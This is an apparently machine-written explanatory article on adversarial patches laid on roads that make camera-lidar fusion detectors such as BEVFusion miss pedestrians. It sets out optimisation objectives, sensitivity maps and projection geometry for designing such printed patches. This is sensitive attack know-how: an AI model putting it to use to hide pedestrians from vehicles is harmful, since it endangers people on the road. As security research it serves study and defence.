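# Adversarial patches on the road and missed pedestrians in camera-lidar perception

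## How a self-driving car detects a pedestrian, and what an adversarial patch is

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern of limited size, computed to make a neural network err when the patch appears in a camera image. Attackers can attach one to a traffic sign or the back of a vehicle. They can also lay one on the road, where it is called a ground patch and hides objects without touching them.

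In the case considered here, a self-driving car is stopped at a junction. A printed sheet measuring 2 by 2.5 metres lies on the asphalt a few metres ahead, and people are crossing nearby. The car has cameras and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The laser pulses return from the people's bodies just as they would without the sheet, but the software that combines the data from both sensors fails to report the people. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested a similar scene in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, with three volunteers on a closed road. With the sheet in place, a detector's average score for the three fell from 0.672 to 0.217, below the 0.3 threshold for reporting a person. They photographed the scene from a tripod and paired the photographs with lidar data from an existing recording, so no car drove in the test.

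### From pixels and laser points to the brakes

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, divides the cars' software into perception, planning and control. Perception starts from raw measurements. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) is a widely used collection of these measurements. It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore by cars with six cameras, one lidar and five radars. Cheng and colleagues took their test scenes from *nuScenes*.

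A camera on such a car takes twelve images a second, each 1600 by 900 pixels, and a pedestrian ahead appears in them as a cluster of pixels. The lidar sweeps 32 laser beams around the car twenty times a second and records a point in space for each pulse that comes back. The points are accurate to about 2 centimetres, and the range is about 70 metres. In the lidar data, the pedestrian is a small cloud of points, dense at close range and thinner farther away.

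Neural networks then convert each kind of data into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise the contents of a small region of the image or surrounding space. Many fusion models place both sets of features on a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid around the vehicle, so the grid cell where the pedestrian stands holds features from both the camera and the lidar. The last part of the network, the detection head, converts the merged features into a list of candidate objects. Each candidate has a 3D box, a category such as "pedestrian" and a detection score, which is the detector's confidence in the object.

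The software drops every candidate that scores below a set threshold. Cheng and colleagues chose 0.3 as a compromise between two errors. A low threshold lets through more false positives (reports of objects that do not exist), while a high one causes more false negatives (real objects the detector misses). At 0.3, the software passes a pedestrian's complete box to the next stage if it scores 0.31 but drops it if it scores 0.29.

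A tracker links the remaining boxes from frame to frame, estimates each person's speed and direction, and can often bridge a short gap in detection. Caesar and colleagues proposed measuring the longest gap in each track, because several brief interruptions may be more acceptable than losing an object for seconds at a time. The planner predicts how the tracked objects will move and chooses a path and speed, which the control stage turns into steering, acceleration and braking. Khan and colleagues stress that each module relies on the output of the one before it. If a planner works only from the tracked objects, it will not brake for a person who is missing from them.

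Developers combine sensors because each type has different weaknesses. A camera records edges, colours and lighting, which help to tell a pedestrian from a post, but it does not measure distance directly. Lidar gives precise positions, but its points are sparse and carry less information about what the object is. Radar measures speed and reaches 200 to 300 metres, but its returns are even sparser than lidar's. The fusion models that Cheng and colleagues attacked use only cameras and lidar.

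### Three kinds of camera-lidar fusion

Camera-lidar fusion can happen at different points along this chain. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by whether they merge raw data, features or decisions.

**Data-level fusion** adds information from one sensor to the other's data before the detector runs. In *PointPainting* (2019), a network first scores every pixel of the camera image for each class, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. The software then "paints" each lidar point with the scores of the corresponding pixel, and a lidar detector searches the painted points for objects.

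**Feature-level fusion** takes place inside one neural network, which merges features (numbers computed from each sensor's data) before detecting anything. One example is BEVFusion, a name shared by two separately developed models that Cheng and colleagues call BEVFusion-PKU and BEVFusion-MIT. Both align camera and lidar features in a bird's-eye view before combining them. Such a network produces a single list of detections, so an engineer has no separate camera and lidar results to compare. The weights it learned in training determine how much each sensor counts.

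**Decision-level fusion** merges the finished object lists of separate camera and lidar detectors. In *CLOCs* (2020), the camera detector draws 2D boxes in the image and the lidar detector draws 3D boxes in space. The software projects the lidar boxes into the image, where the two detectors' boxes around the same pedestrian should overlap closely. A small network then computes a final score from each pair. Because this step prunes candidates and can't add new ones, *CLOCs* recommends tuning both detectors to miss as few objects as possible, even if they produce more false detections.

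What we can learn about vehicles from an attack on one kind of fusion depends on which kind the vehicles use. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar perception, lists Apollo and Autoware, two openly available driving systems, as users of decision-level fusion. Cheng and colleagues agree, but they studied mainly feature-level fusion, which most recent research models use. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives the technical reason for that preference, which is that merging finished boxes takes little computation but discards the rich intermediate information that both networks have computed. Cheng and colleagues call both data-level and feature-level fusion "early fusion", whereas Khan and colleagues use that term only for data-level fusion.

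### How researchers score a detector

Researchers usually measure detection quality with average precision (AP), a number between 0 and 1 for one object class. AP combines recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector found, with precision, the share of its detections that were correct. To compute it, researchers sort the detections from highest to lowest score, calculate precision and recall after each one is added, and take the area under the curve of precision against recall.

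Suppose that ten pedestrians stand in a test scene.

| What the detector reports | Recall reached | AP |
|---|---|---|
| All ten pedestrians, nothing else | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Seven pedestrians, nothing else | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Seven pedestrians, plus one false report with the highest score of all | 0.7 | 0.53 |

In the last row the false report comes first, so precision is 1/2 after the first correct report, 2/3 after the next, and so on up to 7/8. Each correct report adds a tenth of recall, so AP is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5 + 5/6 + 6/7 + 7/8) / 10, or about 0.53. Caesar and colleagues use a slightly stricter version, which ignores the parts of the curve where recall or precision is under 10% and rescales the rest. With that version, the middle row's AP would be about 0.67 instead of 0.70.

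To count as correct on nuScenes, a detection must also place the centre of its box within a set distance of the true centre on the ground. The final score averages the results for distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, so a box that is 1.5 metres off counts as correct only at 2 and 4 metres. Many other benchmarks require the predicted and true boxes to overlap, but a pedestrian takes up so little ground that a small error in position leaves no overlap. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes, so a detector with an AP of 0.7 for pedestrians and 0.9 for cars has an mAP of 0.8.

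*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that the nuScenes benchmark leaves out of its evaluation every object from which neither lidar nor radar received a return. Every pedestrian who counts as missed on nuScenes therefore produced at least one lidar or radar return.

AP can also mislead, because it depends on the order of the scores, not their values. If a patch lowered the scores of all ten pedestrians from 0.7 to 0.2, and no false report scored higher, an AP computed over all candidates would stay at 1. But a car with a threshold of 0.3 would miss all ten. So a fall in AP and a fall in detection score are separate findings, and the threshold used for each figure matters.

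In 2019, Caesar and colleagues compared a lidar detector with a camera detector. The lidar detector was much better on pedestrians, with an AP of 0.597 against 0.370, but nearly useless on bicycles, with 0.011 against 0.245, because a bicycle's thin frame returns few laser points. Cheng and colleagues compiled published results for later fusion models, comparing versions trained on one sensor or both. BEVFusion-PKU reached an mAP of 0.227 with cameras alone, 0.649 with lidar alone and 0.679 with both; for BEVFusion-MIT the figures were 0.333, 0.576 and 0.664. These figures don't show how a model trained on both sensors behaves when the camera image is misleading, because a model trained without cameras never came to depend on them. The camera may therefore still be a useful target for an attack, even though lidar evidently contributes most of the accuracy.

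### Adversarial patches before fusion

Attacks differ greatly in how much the attacker needs to know. Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, call an attack white-box if the attacker has complete knowledge of the system, including the structure and parameters of its neural network, and black-box if the attacker can only observe its output. With complete knowledge, an attacker can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the detection score, then adjust the pattern step by step to move the score in the direction the attacker wants. Cheng and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who might get the model by reverse engineering, from open-source software or through an insider. An attacker without such access has to rely on transfer, which means that an attack computed on one model may also work against a different one.

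The first adversarial patches, now a matter of history, targeted image classifiers, networks that give a whole picture a single label. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, searched for a pattern p that maximises

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ].

Here A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the pattern and pastes it into an image x at a location l. ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and E is the average over many images, locations and transformations. Averaging makes the pattern work on scenes the attacker has never seen. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. To test transfer, they also computed patches on four classifiers and tried them on a fifth. The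 printed patch fooled another developer's phone application only when it filled a large part of the picture.

Brown and colleagues attributed their result to the classifier giving each image only one label. They argued that this label goes to the most conspicuous object, and the patch was more conspicuous than any real object. They therefore expected a detector, which lists many objects, to report a toaster where the patch was and process the rest of the image normally.

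This expectation proved wrong for at least one detector. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) computed a patch against YOLOv3, a fast camera-only detector, by maximising the detector's error on all the objects in the image. They pasted the patch at random places into everyday photographs, covering at most about 8% of the area. The mAP fell from 0.554 to 0.138 with a very low score threshold of 0.001, and from 0.409 to 0.072 with the threshold of 0.5 then customary for live video. When printed on ordinary paper and held before a webcam, the patch suppressed detections of objects it did not touch, including moving ones. Its effect weakened with distance, and it failed against objects that the detector had found with high confidence. Lee and Kolter suggested that a well-made sign on the pavement might hide pedestrians and cars from a vehicle's cameras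 without anyone tampering with them.

That study is also dated, since YOLOv3 was released in 2018 and works on single camera images. But it showed that a pattern in one part of an image can suppress the detection of a person in another part, which is the effect a ground patch depends on.

### The assumption that a second sensor protects

YOLOv3 used only the camera image. A car with lidar has a second measurement of the same pedestrian, which a sheet of paper on the asphalt does not change. Many researchers have concluded that fusing camera and lidar data is itself a defence. Caesar and colleagues cited earlier work saying that several kinds of sensor provide redundancy even "in the face of sabotage", and Cheng and colleagues describe this as the general view in their field. However, researchers have not tested this idea much. Khan and colleagues found that most of their 48 studies attacked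 one sensor in isolation and only a few examined fusion.

The assumption holds only if the lidar measures the pedestrian and that measurement keeps the pedestrian's score above the threshold whatever the camera contributes. A decision-level system keeps a separate lidar list, but someone has to write a rule for when the lists disagree, and Cheng and colleagues consider the question of which sensor to trust unsolved. A feature-level model has no separate lidar list, and nothing in its design guarantees that the lidar features will outweigh the camera features. Cheng and colleagues tested the assumption by altering the camera images and leaving the lidar data unchanged.

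## How a patch seen only by the camera can hide a pedestrian the lidar has measured

A feature-level fusion model merges camera and lidar features, and a patch on the ground changes only the camera features. Whether the model misses a nearby pedestrian depends on how much the patch can change the camera features mapped to the pedestrian's position, and on how much weight the model gives those features.

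### A weighted sum with invented numbers

Cheng and colleagues explain the effect with a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two image features, a1 and a2, and three lidar features, b1, b2 and b3. The network puts all five in one list and computes three fused features from it, each a weighted sum:

c_i = w_i1·a1 + w_i2·a2 + w_i3·b1 + w_i4·b2 + w_i5·b3, for i = 1, 2, 3.

If a patch changes a1 to a1 + Δ and nothing else changes, each fused feature becomes

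c_i′ = c_i + w_i1·Δ.

The lidar terms are unchanged, but every fused feature that gives a1 some weight has shifted. The later layers receive only the fused features, so they can't recover the original values.

In this invented example, all five features equal 1 without the patch, and the patch lowers a1 to −1.

| Fused feature | Weight on a1 | Weight on a2 | Weight on b1 | Weight on b2 | Weight on b3 | Value without patch | Value with patch |
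|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| c2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| c3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The model of Cheng and colleagues stops at the fused features, so the example uses one more invented step to produce a detection score. This step adds the three fused features, subtracts 4.7, and applies the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Without the patch, the sum is 5.5 and the score is σ(0.8), or 0.69. With the patch, the sum is 3.5 and the score is σ(−1.2), or 0.23. At a threshold of 0.3, the software drops the pedestrian, even though lidar supplied three-quarters of the original sum and its features did not change.

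Now suppose the camera fails completely and both image features become 0. The sum is then 4.1 and the score is σ(−0.6), or 0.35, so the software still reports the pedestrian. In this example, a misleading image does more harm than no image because the patch pushes a1 to a value that counts as evidence against a pedestrian. Many networks don't allow features below zero, but an attacker can get the same effect in them by raising a feature with a negative weight.

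### Missing images and misleading images

Tests on real fusion models show a similar difference. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a BEVFusion model's mAP was 0.692 with clean data and 0.626 with all six camera images missing. The mAP was even lower when the images were present but damaged. It was 0.588 with all six severely darkened and 0.600 with simulated water drops on the lenses, although neither disturbance was designed to deceive the model.

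Results for missing cameras alone can therefore make a model seem safer than it is. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced BEVFusion-PKU in *BEVFusion* and found that losing the front camera lowered its mAP only from 0.679 to 0.659. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) removed all six cameras from BEVFusion-MIT, and its mAP fell from 0.669 to 0.562. When they removed the lidar data instead, its mAP fell to zero, so by this measure lidar is by far the more important sensor. Yet a single ground patch lowered each model's mAP by more than a third in the one scene where Cheng and colleagues measured this.

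An earlier paper, *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021), shows this more directly with AVOD, an older fusion model that uses one front camera. The researchers took 600 scenes and paired the image from each one with the lidar data from each of the others. Despite the mismatch, 91% of the boxes were still correct according to the lidar, so AVOD evidently relied mostly on lidar. The researchers then used full knowledge of the model to compute small changes to the image pixels, which made 97% of the 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists it had detected disappear from its output.

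A computed patch pasted onto vehicles in the images hid 64% of them, while patches of random noise in the same places hid none. All the tests used image files and a model that is now out of date. But they show that a model can follow its lidar almost every time the camera and lidar disagree by accident, and still fail when someone computes a patch to make them disagree.

The weighted sum leaves one thing unexplained. Every fusion model gives its image features some weight, so the argument applies to all six that Cheng and colleagues attacked, but a patch on the road harmed only two of them. In the example, the change Δ was simply assumed. In a real model, pixels on the road have to cause it. Cheng and colleagues write the influence of a single pixel x on the attacker's loss L (a number that falls as the detection scores fall) as

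∂L/∂x = Σ_j [ Σ_k (∂L/∂c_k)·w_kj ]·∂a_j/∂x.

The last factor, ∂a_j/∂x, measures how much image feature a_j changes when the pixel changes. The weight w_kj determines how much of that change passes into fused feature c_k, and ∂L/∂c_k gives the effect of the fused feature on the scores. If any of the three factors is zero along a path, the pixel has no influence through it. A ground patch can therefore hide a pedestrian only if the network's design connects road pixels to features that affect the pedestrian's score.

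### From the camera image to a top-down grid

BEV fusion provides several such connections. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes how BEVFusion-MIT first shrinks each camera image to 704 by 256 pixels. A network called the image backbone then converts it into a grid of 88 by 32 features, one for every block of 8 by 8 pixels.

These features still have no position in space. For each one, the network estimates a probability for each of 118 distances, starting at 1 metre and spaced half a metre apart. The software places a copy of the feature at each distance along the camera's line of sight, scaled by the probability. If the probability is 0.6 at 10 metres and 0.3 at 10.5 metres, the copies at those two points have 0.6 and 0.3 of the feature's strength. Six cameras produce about two million such points per frame. The software divides the ground into square cells, for example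 0.4 metres wide, and combines all the features within each cell, whatever their height.

In the lidar branch, a second network computes features from the laser points and flattens them onto the same grid. According to *AdvMTO* (2026), a study of adversarial objects placed in driving scenes, BEVFusion uses the current lidar sweep and the nine before it. At twenty sweeps a second, the lidar features in a pedestrian's cell combine about half a second of measurements.

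Each cell now has a list of camera features and a list of lidar features, which the software joins end to end. Because the distance estimates are imprecise, a pedestrian's camera features often land slightly away from their lidar features. Liu and colleagues correct for this with convolution layers, which compute new features for each cell from that cell and its neighbours. The weighted sum in the invented example is a simplified version of this step.

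The fused grid then goes to the detection head, which is a transformer in the models that Cheng and colleagues chose. A transformer is a type of network that compares the items in one list with those in another and combines them according to how well they match. Here one list holds queries, each representing a candidate object, and the other holds the fused features of the scene. The head updates each query using the features that match it, and a small network converts the result into a detection. In both BEVFusion models, the queries also come from the fused grid, so a disturbance in the grid can affect both which candidates the head processes and the features used to update them.

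### How pixels on the road reach a pedestrian's cell

Cheng and colleagues put their patch 7 metres ahead of the car. If a person stood one metre to the side of it, the person's cell would contain undisturbed lidar features, and the patch would cover none of the pixels that show the person. The patch can still affect that cell in several ways.

The patch can first affect the person's features inside the image backbone. The backbone computes each feature from a wide area of the image, so the features for the person's legs depend partly on the asphalt around them. If the patch changes those features, the software carries the change to the person's cell along with everything else it has computed about the person.

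A patch could also interfere with the conversion to the grid. The distance estimates come from the image too, so a patch that alters them could send the person's camera features to the wrong cells. The lidar features would then be in a cell with little or no support from the camera. The patch's own features also spread along the camera's lines of sight. Because the software disregards height when it fills the cells, some of these features could land behind the patch, where another person may be standing.

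After the camera and lidar features are joined, the convolution layers mix neighbouring cells. With cells 0.4 metres wide, the patch covers about five by six of them, and a person one metre from its edge is two or three cells away. Each 3-by-3 convolution layer carries information one cell further, so a few layers are enough for information from the patch to reach the person's cells. The transformer head can then combine features from cells that are farther apart.

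BEVFusion-PKU has an additional path that covers the whole grid. Liang and colleagues added a gate that computes

F_out = σ(W·avg(F))·F,

where F is the fused grid, avg(F) is the average of each feature over all the cells, and W is a matrix of learned weights. The result is one factor between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the software multiplies that feature by the factor in every cell. If a patch shifts the average, it changes the scaling at a pedestrian's cell at any distance. The effect may be small, because a patch covers very few of the grid's cells. The gate itself added only 0.006 to the model's mAP in their tests, so researchers could remove it and attack the model again at little cost in accuracy.

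Several 2026 studies of faulty sensors describe the same weakness in shared grids. Dong and colleagues use the term "feature leakage" for what happens when features from an unreliable sensor enter the shared grid and distort what the detection head receives. They attribute it to how developers optimise these models, typically on clean data. Zhang and colleagues add that corrupted features can suppress valid evidence from the other sensor, which is what happens to the lidar features of a hidden pedestrian. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes the camera and lidar features in BEVFusion as tightly coupled and proposes separating what the two sensors have in common from the rest.

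Dong et al. and Zhang et al. tested the effects of lost sensors, bad weather and poor light, but not of computed patterns such as adversarial patches. Their results support the claim that errors from one sensor spread through the grid, but don't show how much an attacker could gain from this.

Systems that combine sensor data in a shared grid must also resolve which sensor to trust, as decision-level systems must when their object lists disagree. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that disagreement between camera and radar indicates a fault but does not always reveal which sensor caused it. Lidar can return points from things that are not people, and a fusion model uses the camera partly to rule those out.

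### Mapping the sensitive parts of an image

The architecture shows where influence could travel, but not how much of it arrives after training. In principle, an attacker could measure this by computing a separate patch for every part of the image and comparing the results, but that would take far too long. Cheng and colleagues instead compute a sensitivity map in a single optimisation. Two things change together in the course of it: a perturbation p, which is a replacement image of the same size as the camera image, and a mask M, which determines how much of the replacement shows through at each point. The altered image is

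x′ = x·(1 − M) + p·M.

Where M is 0 the original pixel stays as it was, and where M is 1 the perturbation replaces it completely. The optimisation searches for the p and M that minimise

L_adv + λ·L_mask,

where L_adv is the mean of the squared detection scores that the model produces from x′ and the unchanged lidar data, L_mask is the mean of the squared mask values, and λ sets the balance between the two. Cheng and colleagues set λ to 1.

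Lowering the detection scores requires changing the image, which takes high mask values, but high values increase the second term. The mask therefore stays high only where changing the pixels lowers the scores enough to outweigh this penalty. To push the mask towards 0 or 1, the researchers compute it as M = ½·tanh(γ·m) + ½, where the optimisation adjusts m and γ controls how fast this happens. Each m applies to a block of 2 by 2 pixels. After 2,000 steps, they display M as a heat map, with sensitive areas shown as bright. One map takes about 1.2 hours on a single graphics processor.

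These sensitivity maps highlight the parts of an image where an attacker could do damage, which can include bare road. They differ from the heat maps researchers commonly use to explain a network's decisions, which highlight the parts the network relied on. To detect a pedestrian, the network should rely on the pedestrian.

To sort the models, the researchers compare the average mask value inside the boxes of detected objects with the average outside them, over ten scenes. A model is object-sensitive if

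average of M on objects > 3 × average of M elsewhere,

and globally sensitive otherwise. To take invented values, a model with averages of 0.6 on objects and 0.1 elsewhere has a ratio of 6 and is object-sensitive. One with 0.6 and 0.4 has a ratio of 1.5 and is globally sensitive. The factor of 3 is a choice, and two models with ratios of 2.9 and 3.1 would get different labels while behaving almost identically.

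Cheng and colleagues sorted six fusion models and, for comparison, BEVFormer, which uses only cameras.

| Model | How image features enter the detector | Image backbone | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | Spread into a top-down grid and joined to lidar features | Swin transformer | Globally sensitive |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Spread into a top-down grid and joined to lidar features | Swin transformer | Globally sensitive |
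| TransFusion | Combined with lidar features by a transformer | ResNet | Object-sensitive |
| DeepInteraction | Combined with lidar features by a transformer | ResNet | Object-sensitive |
| UVTR | Aligned with lidar features in small 3D blocks | ResNet | Object-sensitive |
| PointAugmenting | Attached to individual lidar points | Convolutional network | Object-sensitive |
| BEVFormer | Camera only | ResNet | Object-sensitive |

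The bright areas lay mainly on vehicles and pedestrians for the five object-sensitive models, but spread across the whole scene, including the road and the walls, for the two BEVFusion models. The researchers also tested DeepInteraction and BEVFusion-PKU with mask blocks two, four and eight times as wide, and the pattern stayed much the same.

A map of this kind may not show where a patch would work, because the optimisation can change every pixel of the image at once. A region might appear sensitive only in combination with others, whereas a patch has to work alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore computed separate patches of 50 by 50 pixels in one scene and put them either on the road or on objects. The road patch had no significant effect on DeepInteraction, but it caused BEVFusion-PKU to miss nearby objects. A patch on two pedestrians lowered their scores in both models. The effect was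 mostly confined to those two people in DeepInteraction but spread to objects around them in BEVFusion-PKU.

This check covers only two models and one scene, but the larger attacks on all seven models showed the same pattern. Ground patches worked on the two globally sensitive models and barely affected the other five. Object-sensitive models are still vulnerable to patches attached to the person or vehicle itself.

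### The image backbone as an explanation

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the image backbone. Both globally sensitive models use a Swin transformer, while TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and BEVFormer use ResNet, an older convolutional network. A ResNet layer typically combines 3 by 3 blocks of neighbouring values, so its features depend mainly on nearby parts of the image. A Swin transformer uses self-attention, which lets the features of each part depend on more distant parts. With Swin, a pattern on the road would then have more influence on the features of a pedestrian some distance from it, and ∂a_j/∂x in the earlier formula would be larger for pixels far from the person.

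Swin and ResNet both combine information from distant pixels, though to different degrees. Swin computes attention within small windows and shifts the windows between layers, so information crosses the image in steps. ResNet stacks dozens of layers and shrinks the image along the way, so its later features also depend on areas much wider than three pixels. We can't tell from the backbone alone how strongly distant pixels count after training, so the explanation needs to be tested with an experiment.

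Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet50 backbone and computed a new sensitivity map, in which the sensitive regions were more concentrated on objects. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because it changes the backbone within a single fusion design. But they judged the retrained model only by its map and reported no ground-patch attack on it. Less brightness on the road in the map suggests that such an attack would be weaker, but how much weaker is unknown. The greater concentration on objects also doesn't establish that the model would pass the test for object sensitivity.

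BEVFormer gives the explanation some further support, because it is object-sensitive even though it also builds a top-down grid and has no lidar. So neither a top-down grid nor heavy reliance on cameras is enough to make a model globally sensitive. PointAugmenting fits the explanation too. Cheng and colleagues leave it out of their list of models with ResNet backbones, but elsewhere they describe its image network as convolutional.

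The two BEVFusion models share a backbone, but both also spread every camera feature into the grid by estimated distance. Liu and colleagues point out that, with a 32-beam lidar, designs that attach camera features to lidar points match fewer than 5% of the camera features to a point and discard the rest. In a model like PointAugmenting, most features from a road patch would therefore never reach the detector, whatever the backbone.

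TransFusion and DeepInteraction create their candidate objects, called queries, from lidar features, so a pedestrian the lidar has measured is more likely to at least become a candidate. The BEVFusion models create their queries from features that already include camera data.

How the network is trained may also matter. Liu and colleagues trained all of BEVFusion-MIT together, whereas many earlier fusion methods kept the image backbone fixed and trained only the rest of the network. A backbone that adapts to the fusion task could produce features the detector depends on more heavily, which would raise the weights in the sum. They also trained a version with a fixed Swin backbone. Its mAP was 0.661, compared with 0.664 for the standard version and 0.653 for one with ResNet50, so all three are accurate enough to compare fairly under attack.

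Two experiments would largely settle the matter. The first is to compute a new ground patch for the retrained ResNet version of BEVFusion-MIT, since a patch made for the original could fail only because it doesn't transfer. The second is to give TransFusion a Swin backbone and test it with a patch on the road. If the model then missed pedestrians near the patch, the backbone would be enough to cause global sensitivity in a model that has no shared top-down grid of camera and lidar features. If it still detected them, the way BEVFusion merges data from the two sensors would have to be part of the cause.

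## What changes between an attack on image files and a printed sheet on the road

Park and colleagues attacked AVOD by changing the pixels of stored images, and the optimisation behind a sensitivity map can replace any part of an image. An attacker on the street can't edit the image and can only put something in the scene for the car's camera to photograph.

### Editing pixels and changing the road

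In a digital attack, the attacker changes the image after the camera has captured it:

x′ = x + δ, with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Here x is the original image, δ contains the changes, and the limit ε usually keeps them too small for a person to notice. The attacker knows x exactly and can compute a new δ for every frame. To do this in a real car, the attacker would need access to the vehicle's computer or its link to the camera. Someone with that access could do more direct damage, such as deleting a pedestrian from the list of detected objects. Digital attacks are therefore more useful for studying a network's weaknesses than for predicting what someone might do to a car.

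A physical attacker has to settle on a pattern before the car arrives. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, write the resulting image as

x′ = A(x, p, τ),

where p is the pattern and τ stands for the physical conditions, such as scale, rotation, viewpoint and light. The attacker chooses p but has little control over τ.

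| | Digital attack | Ground patch |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Pixels, after capture | The road surface, before capture |
| Where the changes appear | Anywhere in the image | Only where the camera sees the sheet |
| Size of the changes | Usually very small | Anything a printer can produce |
| Pattern over time | Can differ in every frame | The same in every frame |
| What acts on the pattern afterwards | Only the software's own processing | Light, weather, lens, exposure and motion |

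In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider physical attacks harder to design for these reasons, but closer to real threats. A physical attack can still be white-box. For example, Cheng and colleagues computed their printed sheet for BEVFusion-PKU.

### Averaging over conditions

A pattern computed for a single photograph may fail as soon as the light changes or a pedestrian takes a step. Researchers therefore search for one that works well on average, as Brown and colleagues did with their toaster sticker. For a fusion model, the objective is

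min over p of E[ (1/N)·Σ_i s_i(A(x, p, τ), l)² ].

Here s_1 to s_N are the detection scores and l is the unchanged lidar data. The mean squared score is the same one used for the sensitivity maps, but E now averages it over many recorded scenes (x, l) and random conditions τ, a method called expectation over transformation.

Suppose pattern A lowers a pedestrian's score to 0.05 in one of five views but leaves it at 0.6 in the other four, while pattern B lowers it to 0.25 in all five. The mean squared score is 0.29 for A and 0.06 for B, so the optimisation selects B. At a detection threshold of 0.3, A hides the pedestrian in one view and B in all five. A digital attacker who knew that the car would record exactly the view in which A works would choose A.

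The result depends on which conditions the researchers include. Cheng and colleagues averaged over frames recorded while the car waited at a traffic light at one junction, and over random changes in the patch's brightness, contrast and saturation. They computed the pattern on the first 245 frames and tested it on the remaining 245. The pattern therefore had to work as people and vehicles moved, but not from a different position or at another junction.

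An average can also be low even though the patch fails completely in some rare condition. If the average left out rain and the patch fails in rain, that failure doesn't show that rain protects the car, because another patch computed with rain in mind might still work.

### Perspective and distance

To predict how a sheet on the road will look, researchers project it into the image. For a level camera at height g above a flat road, a point on the road that is a distance Z ahead and X to the side appears at

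u = f·X/Z and v = f·g/Z,

where u is the number of pixels to the side of the image centre, v is the number of pixels below the horizon, and f is the focal length in pixels. Cheng and colleagues do the same calculation for every pixel of the patch, after rotating the sheet and moving it to its place on the road.

For example, a sheet 2 metres wide and 2.5 metres long might lie on the road with its centre 7 metres from a camera that is 1.5 metres high and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Its near edge is then 5.75 metres away and its far edge 8.25 metres away. The near edge appears 261 pixels below the horizon (1.5 × 1,000/5.75) and the far edge 182 pixels below it, so the sheet is 79 pixels high in the image. It is 348 pixels wide at the near edge and 242 at the far edge, which makes it a trapezium with an area of about 23,000 pixels.

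| Distance to centre of sheet | Width at near and far edge (pixels) | Height (pixels) | Area (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | 348 and 242 | 79 | 23,000 |
| 10 m | 229 and 178 | 38 | 7,700 |
| 20 m | 107 and 94 | 9 | 900 |

The area falls roughly with the cube of the distance:

area ≈ f²·g·W·L/d³,

where W and L are the sheet's width and length and d is the distance to its centre. The width in the image shrinks in proportion to the distance. The height shrinks with its square, because the camera also sees the sheet at an ever flatter angle. A sheet of the same size on the back of a lorry shrinks only with the square of the distance. It would cover about 102,000 pixels at 7 metres, more than four times as many as the sheet on the road.

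The detector may receive even fewer pixels, because many models shrink the image first. If a model halves each side, the sheet at 10 metres is 19 pixels high, which is between two and three rows of the 8-by-8 blocks that BEVFusion-MIT converts into features. This is consistent with the steep loss of effect that Cheng and colleagues measured beyond about 9 metres.

Image resolution matters for a related reason. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that patches worn by pedestrians worked poorly on driving images of 1,200 pixels or more if they had been computed on images of about 600 pixels. Pedestrians take up a smaller part of the driving images, and so do their patches. A success rate measured on everyday photographs may therefore not apply to a car's camera.

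The projection also assumes that the road and the sheet are flat. At a distance of 7 metres, a fold that lifts part of the paper by 5 centimetres moves that part of the pattern about 7 pixels up the image, nearly a tenth of the sheet's height in the image. The random changes that Cheng and colleagues list affect only colour, so they don't prepare the pattern for folds or a sloping road.

### When the car moves: the Dirty Road study

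A printed sheet stays in the same place in the camera image while the car is stopped, but it grows and shifts as the car drives toward it. Sato, Shen and colleagues had to solve this problem in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), an early study of road patches presented at USENIX Security in 2021. Their patches targeted automated lane centering, a driver-assistance function that finds the lane lines with a camera and steers the car between them. They attacked the 2019 version in OpenPilot, an open-source system that drivers can install in many ordinary cars. The patches looked like dirty asphalt repairs and made the detected lane bend, so that the car would steer out of its real lane. The study did not involve pedestrians or camera-lidar fusion.

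Fooling such a system for a single frame achieves almost nothing, because the software limits how quickly the steering can turn. At 72 km/h, an error in one frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, but the car must move 73.5 centimetres to leave a highway lane. The patch therefore has to work in many successive frames. Each success also changes the next frame, because once the car has steered left, its camera records the patch from farther left.

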